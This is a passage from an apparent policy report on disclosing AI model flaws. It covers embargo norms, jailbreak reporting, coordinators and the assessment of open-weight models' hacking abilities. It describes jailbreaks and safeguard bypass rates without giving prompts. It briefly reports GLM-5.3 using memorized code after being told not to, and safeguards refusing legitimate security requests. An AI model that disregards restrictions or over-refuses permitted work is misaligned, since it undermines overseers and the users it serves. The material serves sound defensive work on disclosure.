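| Awareness | How many answers or reasoning traces mentioned a test, and how the group searched for them |
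| Interests | Who paid, who gave free access, who could change or delay the report, and any work for the developer's rivals |
| Other models | Which models the group compared, when and how it chose them, and whether all had the same filters and instructions |
| Costs | Prices and their date, and whether the total includes failed attempts |

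## Reporting a flaw to a developer who may not answer

The British group has to tell Zhipu about the takeover vulnerability in its software and the 40 harmful answers from its model. Software security has a well-tried procedure for reporting such vulnerabilities, which works tolerably well even if Zhipu never replies. The procedure fits the harmful answers poorly because people disagree about whether such answers are a flaw, how serious they are and who should be told about them.

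### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder first confirms the vulnerability, ideally by reproducing it on a clean copy of the software, and notes the exact version. Next, the finder looks for the maker's security contact and privately sends enough detail for an engineer to repeat the attack. The two sides agree on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then, while the maker writes and tests a fix. If the maker doesn't answer, or talks between the two sides break down, the finder can bring in a coordinator. The coordinator approaches the maker again, warns other companies that use the same code and helps to settle the date. Publication comes last, preferably once users can install the fix.

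Secrecy before the publication date prevents attackers from learning about the flaw before users can protect themselves, and the date keeps the developer from leaving it unrepaired indefinitely. ISO/IEC 29147 (2020), the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, names a third goal, to give users enough information to judge their own risk, so publication has a purpose even if no fix exists.

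The procedure can work quickly even when the developer has not agreed to cooperate. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, examined DeepSeek's public-facing servers on its own initiative and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. An outsider could have taken full control of the database, according to Fortune (2025). CyberScoop reported that DeepSeek secured it within hours of hearing from Wiz, which published its account on 29 January. Wiz says its researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, though its description of plain-text chats suggests that they saw some of the chats.

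DeepSeek could easily act on this report because it could check the claim in minutes, nobody could argue that an open database of private chats was acceptable, and it could fix the flaw by closing access to a database it controlled. A report that a model gives harmful answers takes longer to check, the developer can argue that the answers are acceptable, and the flaw is harder to fix.

### How long finders wait

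Finders disagree about how long an embargo should last. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is to publish after 45 days, whether or not the maker has a fix. CERT/CC concedes that this deadline is hard for a large organization to meet, and doubts that a shorter one would achieve anything.

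Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Security companies set their own deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows 120 days, while RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* sets much shorter deadlines.

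| Finder or coordinator | Deadline if no fix appears | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers already use the flaw, later if the repair requires changing an industry standard |
| Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* | 90 days | 7 days if attackers already use the flaw, up to 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | May give its own customers the details earlier |
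| RCE Security | 45 days | 14 days if the maker never responds |

VulnCheck's exception helps its customers defend themselves, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to prefer a long embargo while everyone else remains uninformed. An evaluator with no customers doesn't have this conflict of interest.

In July 2025, Project Zero also announced a trial of telling the public more during the embargo (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The first list, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), included two reports about Microsoft Windows filed on 17 July with a deadline of 15 October, but gave no technical details.

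An evaluator could copy this practice with a developer who doesn't answer, since customers who see the notice can ask the developer what it is doing about the flaw. The notice is riskier for a small product than for Windows. If Zhipu's software for running models has only a few parts that accept outside connections, an attacker who learns just the software's name will have a good idea of where to look.

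Stating the deadline at the start is a less risky habit to copy. Google Project Zero (2019) includes a standard sentence in every first report saying that the bug is "subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." A developer that has read this can't later claim that publication came without warning.

### What a finder may do about silence

The ISO/IEC standard is of limited help here because it is written for makers that choose to practise disclosure. It covers how they should receive, track and acknowledge reports. The British group can refer Zhipu to the standard but can't make Zhipu follow it.

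According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a maker that has responded before counts as non-responsive if it has left repeated messages unanswered for at least two weeks. An agreed publication date must also have passed or, if there was no date, six weeks must have gone by since the maker's last response. The finder may then send the maker a courtesy copy and publish a few days later, or hand the case to a coordinator.

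If the finder has never managed to reach the maker, CERT/CC offers the same two choices with no minimum wait. It notes that makers often become easier to reach after someone publishes a vulnerability or two without their involvement. If the maker reads the report and refuses to act, the finder's obligation to coordinate effectively ends. If the maker has a history of threatening people, the finder can ask a coordinator to pass on the report anonymously.

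A finder who gives a case to CERT/CC doesn't have to decide how long to wait for a reply. CERT/CC generally counts its 45 days to publication from its own first attempt to contact the maker, so the maker can't delay publication by not replying. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if the maker doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert companies that build on the product, sends the maker a reminder and publishes. CERT/CC can also decline a case, for example because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.

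Even well-funded AI developers often don't reply to reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe a report that Barton-Cooper sent to the American developer xAI in October 2025. The report covered a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper sent it to the address that xAI's bounty programme gives for model problems and received only an automated reply.

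Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may fear liability, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, and an understaffed safety team could also explain it.

### What breaks when the flaw is in a model

#### Flaws that appear only sometimes

An engineer can usually confirm a conventional vulnerability in one attempt, but a model may give a harmful answer to a request on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday. If the chance of a harmful answer is p, an engineer who tries the request n times sees at least one with probability

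1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a request succeeds 8% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reasonably close the report. The engineer would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. Zhipu can't work out from the group's figure of 40 in 500 how often any single request succeeds, so the group should repeat some of the 40 many times and report each rate.

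Users also expect models to make some mistakes, so an evaluator has to argue that the failure rate is too high for the kind of harm involved. People who find conventional vulnerabilities rarely need to do this. In an example from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a report that a spam filter missed one email is almost worthless, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. The paper adds that some failures are unacceptable even once.

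#### No agreed scale of severity

Software security has a standard scoring system, CVSS, that helps developers decide which flaws to fix first. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks and published a draft of one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much a jailbreak adds to what a user can do and how many tasks it helps with. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't score a jailbreak that produces a harassing message.

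Without a shared severity scale, developers grade reports themselves, often by private rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have an incentive to grade low, since many like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Evaluators have an incentive to grade high, because a severe finding attracts more attention and funding. The British group would do better to leave out the severity rating and report which requests succeeded, whether they needed a jailbreak, and what a user could do with any answers a search engine wouldn't have provided.

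#### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. In the policies that did address AI, the chance that a company would accept a report depended heavily on its subject:

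| Kind of problem | Share of relevant policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Companies are much more willing to take reports of attacks on their own property than reports of what their models tell people. One reason is that many people see jailbreaks as an unavoidable weakness of current models, and a company that paid for each report might receive thousands. Google, for example, says such problems need long-term work and prefers users to report them through buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack, and that ordinary feedback received no acknowledgement. Google may be right that a bounty isn't the best way to fix these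 problems, but a researcher with a serious finding still needs a person to send it to.

#### One flaw in many developers' models

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, the first of which affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot, with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC notified five of the developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, giving most of them 50 days' notice and X 17 days.

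Of the seven companies in CERT/CC's list of responses, only DeepSeek had a statement on record. DeepSeek thanked the reporters but said that the model had hallucinated the internal details it supposedly leaked, and that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability." CERT/CC therefore lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak in one part of its notice and as affected in another. For Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, the entry reads "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

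The other six may still have taken some action. According to the same notice, various affected companies had given statements and changed their services, which is hard to reconcile with the list. But the case counts against the idea that Chinese developers are the ones who don't answer.

Every additional company that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely, so CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes when many parties are involved. AI companies' contracts can cause the opposite problem by keeping a flaw secret from people who need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons through bounty programmes whose confidentiality agreements have no end date. A researcher who signs one may be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires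 no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other companies. Evaluators should read these terms before they submit anything, because they cannot choose a different route afterwards.

### The flaw report and who decides its scope

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI field should borrow three conventions from software security. Evaluators would submit standard flaw reports, and developers would run programmes to receive them and protect evaluators with safe harbours. The paper's 34 authors include people from Google and Microsoft, so the proposal has some support inside the industry.

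According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the report should identify the system, give the relevant times, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and include tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also give a statistical measure of how often bad answers appear. An engineer who received this measure from the British group would know to try a request 36 times instead of once.

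The proposal includes a checklist for evaluators and asks each developer to publish rules of engagement, which are then used to judge whether an evaluator acted in good faith. If a company has no rules, the evaluator has to adopt some independently and state them in the report. Sensible rules would be to use only one's own accounts and copies, stop as soon as other people's data appears, and ask for nothing in return. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced makers react badly when a first message asks about a reward, because it looks like extortion.

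The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on the developer to decide what is in scope. Longpre and Appel urge companies to define flaws broadly and include safety as well as security. But the figures from Piao and colleagues suggest that companies don't reliably do this on their own, and a third of them have put nothing in scope. A developer could also make its record look better by narrowing its policy.

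Software security handles scope better. CERT/CC advises software makers to act on reports outside their programme's scope if they can fix the problem. On this view, the scope determines which reports a company promises to reward and has no bearing on whether a problem is real. An evaluator can also cite a developer's other documents to challenge a narrow policy. For example, DeepSeek's terms forbid users to generate instructions for crimes, so the company could hardly claim that a model that readily writes them is working as intended.

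Cattell and colleagues (2024) define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope in the model card, the document in which a developer describes what its model is for. Under their scheme, if the developer rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask to see the developer's private data before it decides. The panel can also extend the scope to common uses that the developer never planned. For example, if a large share of a general chatbot's users were asking medical questions, the panel could bring those questions into scope even if the company had excluded them.

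The panel is an improvement because the developer no longer judges its own case, but the developer still writes the card. Cattell and colleagues concede that Mistral, a French developer, had published a card too sparse for their process, and that the stated purpose of a base model can exclude many flaws. A company that wants few reports can write a short card. It can also refuse to give the panel the usage data that would show which uses are common. Organizers tried the scheme at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, with detailed model cards and an adjudication panel. The developer was willing to take part, so the trial did not test the harder case of a developer who won't cooperate.

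By 2026 Longpre's group had largely stopped relying on the developer's scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free online form that accepts every kind of flaw, including any that violates an "implicit" policy. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. If the user answers yes to the last, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. It does this because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime, which few other forms warn people about.

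Only six of the form's fields are compulsory, but engineers often need the optional ones. Developers told the group that they want to know the exact version, whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product, and which country the user was in. A session identifier lets them find the conversation in their logs. The form also has a field for whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question.

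### Which coordinators accept model flaws

Longpre and Appel's other main proposal is a coordination centre for AI. It would receive reports, send them to every company affected, set a period of secrecy and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives an example of this routing, in which Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body that would also grade severity and pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to.

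No organization does all of this in late 2026. Several do part of it, as Longpre and colleagues found when they examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026:

| Organization | What its form accepts | Passes reports on | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| 0DIN, a bounty platform run by Mozilla | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | Yes | No |
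| MITRE ATLAS, a US database of attacks on AI | Incidents | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes |

CERT/CC is the obvious choice for the takeover vulnerability. It has also handled jailbreaks that affected many companies at once, though it called the two it published in 2025 "low severity on their own."

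The 40 harmful answers are harder to report, because CERT/CC could reasonably decide they aren't a vulnerability. 0DIN might accept them as a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. AVID would probably list them, but had no process for telling Zhipu. The AI Incident Database mainly collects cases that have appeared in the news.

FLARE-AI makes the search for a recipient easier by suggesting recipients and sending one report to several of them, including CERT/CC, but it can't make any of them act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted were all American or Canadian, so nobody yet knows whether Zhipu would treat a FLARE-AI report differently from any other unexpected email.

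Governments could give such efforts more weight. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have both supported programmes for disclosing ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Their support encourages companies that were already considering a programme, but doesn't require other companies to start one.

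### A timeline for the British group

Suppose the group is ready to report the takeover vulnerability in January 2027 and Zhipu never replies. A reasonable schedule would look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The group emails Zhipu's security contact in English and Chinese. It gives the version and the steps to reproduce the attack, and says it will publish on 11 April, or earlier through a coordinator if nobody replies. |
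| 25 January | It tries a second channel, such as the private reporting function on the site that hosts Zhipu's code. |
| 1 February | It reports the vulnerability to CERT/CC, with copies of both messages. |
| 5 February | CERT/CC accepts the case and writes to Zhipu. Its 45 days would end on 22 March. |
| 8 February | The group and CERT/CC agree on 29 March instead, because the Spring Festival holiday has just begun in China. |
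| 24 March | CERT/CC sends Zhipu a reminder and the group sends its draft, inviting a statement. |
| 29 March | Both publish, 77 days after the first email. |

The group should keep every message, bounce notice and automated reply. It can then publish a short, exact statement that, as of noon on 29 March, Zhipu had not answered messages sent on 11 and 25 January, 5 February and 24 March. The group shouldn't write that Zhipu "ignored" the report, because Zhipu's engineers may have read it on the first day and be close to a fix. If Zhipu responds later, the group should add the response to the published record, as CERT/CC does even with statements that contradict its own assessment.

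The dates could change. If attackers start to use the vulnerability, the embargo no longer serves its purpose, and the group should immediately publish whatever advice it has. CERT/CC might also turn the case down. It is part of an American university, so it faces the same export question as the Californian co-author before it sends technical details to a company on the Entity List. If it declines, the group would keep its original date of 11 April and send the reminder itself. In either case, the group should assume that Chinese officials will have the report within days of the first email, because the 2021 rules require Zhipu to report the flaw that quickly.

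The harmful answers need a separate, shorter schedule. The group can send Zhipu its figures on 11 January, invite comments and publish the overall rate two weeks later. An attacker can't use the figure of 40 in 500, and there is little reason to wait for a repair that wouldn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. A single combined report would needlessly delay the safety result by two months.

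### Whether silence ends the embargo

RCE Security's policy gives a maker 45 days if it answers and 14 if it doesn't, which reflects the view that a maker loses its embargo by not answering. CERT/CC gives this view some support when it reminds makers that an embargo is a courtesy unless there is a binding agreement. The finder offers time so that the maker can write a fix, and if nobody is writing one, the delay protects no one. Meanwhile, someone else, perhaps a criminal, may find the same flaw. Waiting for silent makers would also reward them for not answering.

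The other view focuses on the people who use the product. They aren't responsible for the developer's silence, but their computers are the ones an attacker would take over after publication. Silence is also poor evidence that nobody is working on a fix, and the whole company could be on holiday for those fourteen days.

I think the second view is closer to right about whom the embargo is for, and the first about who gets to control it.

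A developer that doesn't reply gives up its say over the publication date, its claim to extensions and its chance to correct the draft. Its users still need whatever protection the delay gives them, so the finder should consider what those users could do with the information.

A company that runs Zhipu's software could guard against the takeover vulnerability by disconnecting the software from the internet the same afternoon it was warned, so there is a good case for advising this early without revealing how the attack works. The full details can wait until 29 March. CERT/CC's 45-day wait seems a better default than RCE Security's 14 days when the developer is in another country, because its silence is harder to interpret.

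A working jailbreak is different because it often endangers people who don't use the model. If someone uses the model to attack them, they can't protect themselves by installing an update or switching to another product. Publishing the prompt might embarrass a silent developer into acting, but it would endanger people who had no part in the dispute. If the developer replies that jailbreaks are out of scope, the finder has no further duty to coordinate with it under CERT/CC's advice, but publishing the prompt is still just as dangerous.

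## Deciding whom else to tell and what to publish when no patch is possible

An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model usually achieves very little, because even a willing developer can't get a fix to everyone who has a copy.

Suppose the British group finds, besides its 40 harmful answers, a prompt that makes Zhipu's model comply with 450 of the same 500 requests. Even if Zhipu replies the same day and trains a better version within a month, the old version stays on machines that Zhipu can't find or update. Likewise, anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April can keep running it, although the August version is safer. A filter on Zhipu's own service wouldn't affect downloaded copies, and someone who dislikes the new version's refusals could train them away.

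Much of AI policy takes no account of this. Clark pointed out in *Import AI 465*, shortly before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, that most AI policy relies on a few companies being able to intervene on their own platforms, for example with filters or identity checks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to its models through a platform it controls, but the observation is still correct.

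Whether a corrected release helps depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a prompt injection can make an agent steal its user's files, the people who run the model want the flaw gone, so they will install a better version or add their own checks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, for this flaw and found that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked it. If the model had failed, CAISI could have told everyone who ran it, and most of them would have had reason to act.

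Weak refusals are a harder problem, because the person who would have to install the fix wants the harmful answer. So the evaluator has to look for others who can reduce the damage.

### Who can still act

Companies that run the model for customers can act fastest, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that they have examined it. In documentation quoted by Just Security, Microsoft warns that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to evaluate risk and safety. Those models include the Chinese open-weight ones. Microsoft has said that it tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but according to Just Security no other major provider has publicly claimed to have done this for any Chinese model. A bank that picks a model from a cloud company's catalogue may therefore not learn of a flaw unless an outside evaluator reports it.

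| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and cloud companies | Add a filter, restrict the model or stop offering it | Exact version, the kinds of request that get through, working examples in confidence, the publication date |
| Makers of products built on the model | Change models, take away tools, add checks | When the flaw appears, and whether any instruction or filter reduced it |
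| Sites that distribute weights | Put a warning on the download page | Which versions and retrained copies share the flaw |
| Governments | Repeat the test, warn likely targets, stop buying the model | Evidence of severity, and the method if they will test it |
| Users | Choose another model or keep this one away from some tasks | A plain account of what goes wrong and how often |
| Likely targets of misuse | Repair their own systems | Which kinds of attack the model makes cheaper |

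The developer's licence can help identify the large hosts. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Moonshot should therefore know its largest hosts and could ask them all to add a filter. If Moonshot doesn't answer, the evaluator can find many of the same companies on a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Smaller hosts don't need this agreement, and no one has a list of the people who run K3 at home.

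Companies that build products on the model are harder to find, because they don't always advertise whose model they use. Just Security notes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf had built in models from Zhipu. A programmer who uses such a platform may never have heard of Zhipu and so would ignore a report with that name in its title. Only the platform can reach that programmer, so it should get its own notice.

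A vague notice can do harm, because a host told only that "the model helps hackers" may block every question about security, including those from defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter to readers of the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes, for example, how American closed models turned down a team's security requests and how Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged even a request to scan a program for weaknesses. The British group should send each host a sample of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that the host can check that its filter lets them through.

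Governments are useful recipients, but some also attack computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Vulnerability reports sent there could reach intelligence officers, which is also the worry about China, though British law doesn't force anyone who finds a flaw to report it. The group can reasonably give its figures to any government that asks, but its prompt only to an institute that intends to repeat the test.

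### An assessment published before the weights

An evaluator has the most influence while the developer still holds the only copy of the model. Outsiders seldom get to test an open-weight model at that stage, but they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking capabilities. According to Just Security, AISI had not previously done a standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

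UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to taking control. The second, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

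| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best public models |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American closed models ran with their service safeguards off, so the table compares what the models can do and greatly overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the American ones.

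The institutes were right to label the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for tripping alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Chance could also explain part of K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 on 41 tasks, though K3 also led in the network attack, which makes a real difference more likely.

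Publication on 23 July left Moonshot four days to postpone the release or train the model to refuse more requests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Companies planning to host K3 had more to gain from the early warning, because they learned before they had any customers for it that the model's own safeguards wouldn't stop an attack. Four days is enough time for a host to set up a basic filter, but not for a hospital to secure its network.

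Defenders have longer to prepare if they act on reports about closed models. A hospital that waits for a report on an open-weight model has already used most of that time. AISI had found earlier in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In a passage that Clark quotes, the institute concluded that "cyber defenders have a short window to prepare".

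The early report probably helped attackers very little. Anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's service and see that it didn't refuse, and the institutes published scores but no instructions for an attack. Their testing was less thorough, though, because nobody without the weights can train away the model's safeguards and test it as an attacker would run it. AISI planned a fuller test once the weights were released. It seems right to publish a quick report marked as preliminary and a slower one later. A Just Security writer who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department saw what happens when early results aren't published. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

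An independent group can copy this timing only if the developer offers the model as a service before releasing the weights and announces the release date in advance.

### The reports on GLM-5.3

Zhipu did announce a release date for GLM-5.3's weights. It presented the model in mid-August 2026, gave selected security partners early access and planned to hold the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that the weights came out on 25 August, three days before Zhipu's deadline. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a plan to keep the most sensitive attack functions for vetted partners. This can work on Zhipu's servers, but Zhipu cannot vet someone who runs a downloaded copy.

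The best-known outside assessments all came later:

| Evaluator | Published | Days after the weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of NIST | 17 September | 23 | Most capable open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind leading US systems |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 35 | Working exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos |
| Irregular, a security research company | By 29 October | 65 | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, refused none |
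| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 66 | More than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits |

By then none of the evaluators could affect the release, but their reports could still help hosts, buyers and defenders. How much the reports helped depended on the details they included.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report, is the most useful to hosts. It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. A host can conclude from this that it needs its own filter, without knowing the techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though service filters may explain part of the difference, as they may for CAISI's jailbreak figures for DeepSeek.

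The exploit figures are harder to use. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the 12% and 14%, which make GLM-5.3 look almost equal to Mythos. Zhipu itself claimed a larger gap, with 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen. The tests differed, and the models may have too, because Anthropic's report discusses the earlier Mythos Preview. A reader who has only the percentages can't tell what caused the discrepancy, or how much weight to give a rival's estimate that puts GLM-5.3 closer to Mythos than its maker did.

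Estimates of the gap in months also disagree. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American systems, while Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The choice of tests could explain the difference. When AISI examined GLM-5.2, the model matched a closed model released 4.3 months earlier on short, specific tasks, but in the long network attack it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier. Anyone scheduling repairs should plan for the shorter gap.

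Irregular's report shows how much an evaluator can explain without giving attackers instructions. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model used a compromised application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the simulated networks and coordinated its work across several machines. Defenders can check whether they would notice each of those steps, but an attacker couldn't reconstruct the scenarios from this description. A report that a model succeeded "at least once" should also give the number of attempts, since even a model that rarely succeeds may do so once in enough tries.

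In the same report, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code it had memorized after being told not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably the model obeys restrictions before they give it more access. An evaluator can publish a finding like this in full, because every company that uses the model as an agent needs it and it gives an outside attacker almost no help.

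Some tests of a model also find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* included a set of tasks that asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in real targets. Because the software can be patched even if the model can't, the evaluator should report any vulnerability found this way to the software's maker under an ordinary embargo, and can still publish everything else the next day.

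Japan's AI safety institute divided its findings between a short note and a detailed report, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Other evaluators could do the same, since a company deciding whether to keep using a model is unlikely to read a long report on benchmarks.

### How much of the method to publish

An evaluator can publish the **full method**, including the prompts, code and settings. Others can then repeat the test, and hosts the evaluator didn't notify can check their own filters. This is the best choice if the method is already circulating or the flaw mainly hurts the people who run the model, but a very bad one if the prompt gets a model to help with biological weapons.

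The evaluator can instead publish the **result without the method**, giving the model version, the failure rate, the kinds of request involved, and a few harmless examples. This gives buyers most of what they need, but the developer can deny the finding and readers cannot check who is right. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having a second group repeat the test in confidence and by publishing a digital fingerprint of the withheld prompts.

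**Private notice only** means telling hosts and perhaps governments, but not the public. It suits the rare flaw that a competent attacker could find as soon as they knew it existed. However, it leaves users unwarned, along with any hosts the evaluator doesn't know about. Since no patch will arrive, there is also no natural point at which to tell the public.

In a **staged release**, the evaluator publishes the result at once and the method later. With no patch to wait for, the evaluator has to name in advance some other event to wait for before releasing the method, such as confirmation from the large hosts that their filters work, or someone else publishing the same method. The evaluator also needs to set a date for reconsidering the decision, because the event might never happen.

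### A worked example

The British group has to decide what to do with its prompt. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 200 people would misuse the prompt within a year if the group published it, and that each would cause £10,000 of harm. Publication would also lead some hosts to add filters, which would prevent 15% of the harm. The figure is low because an attacker who meets a filter can download the weights. If the group withholds the prompt, a share *q* of the 200 people will find it, or something equally good, by themselves. The expected harm is then

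publishing: 200 × £10,000 × (1 − 0.15) = £1.7 million

withholding: *q* × 200 × £10,000 = *q* × £2 million.

Publishing does less harm only if *q* is above 85%. The number of attackers and the harm each one does appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out. Two members of the group who agreed about *q* and the filters would therefore have to make the same choice, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the prompt is.

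The group could also send the prompt privately to the hosts it knows. Suppose this prevents 10% of the harm, slightly less than publication would, because some hosts never hear of it.

| Share who would find it anyway (*q*) | Publish the prompt | Withhold it | Withhold it and tell hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £1.7 million | £0.6 million | £0.54 million |
| 90% | £1.7 million | £1.8 million | £1.62 million |

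If the group can notify hosts privately, publishing is the better choice only if *q* is above about 94%. Most of the protection comes from telling the hosts, which the group can do without telling attackers.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats all attackers as equally harmful, but the ones who find the prompt alone are probably more skilled and may do most of the damage. In that case, *q* should be the share of the harm that would happen anyway, which is higher than the share of people and favours publishing. On the other hand, the group can still publish next month if it withholds the prompt today, but it can't take the prompt back once it is out. A wrong guess about *q* also does far more harm if the prompt helps people make weapons than if it helps them write insults. Finally, the example leaves out the pressure that publishing could put on Zhipu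 to train its next model better.

The group can gather some evidence about *q*. It could ask five colleagues with no experience of jailbreaks to spend an afternoon trying to get past the model's safeguards. If four succeed, the prompt is not much of a secret. The group can also look at what attackers are already discussing. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). For a model like that, *q* could well be close to 100%. It would be much lower for a hidden trigger that someone had planted in a model's training data and an evaluator had taken months to find.

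An evaluator therefore risks least by writing openly about the models with the weakest safeguards. Users of those models also have the most to learn from a report.

### Openness, restraint and free advertising

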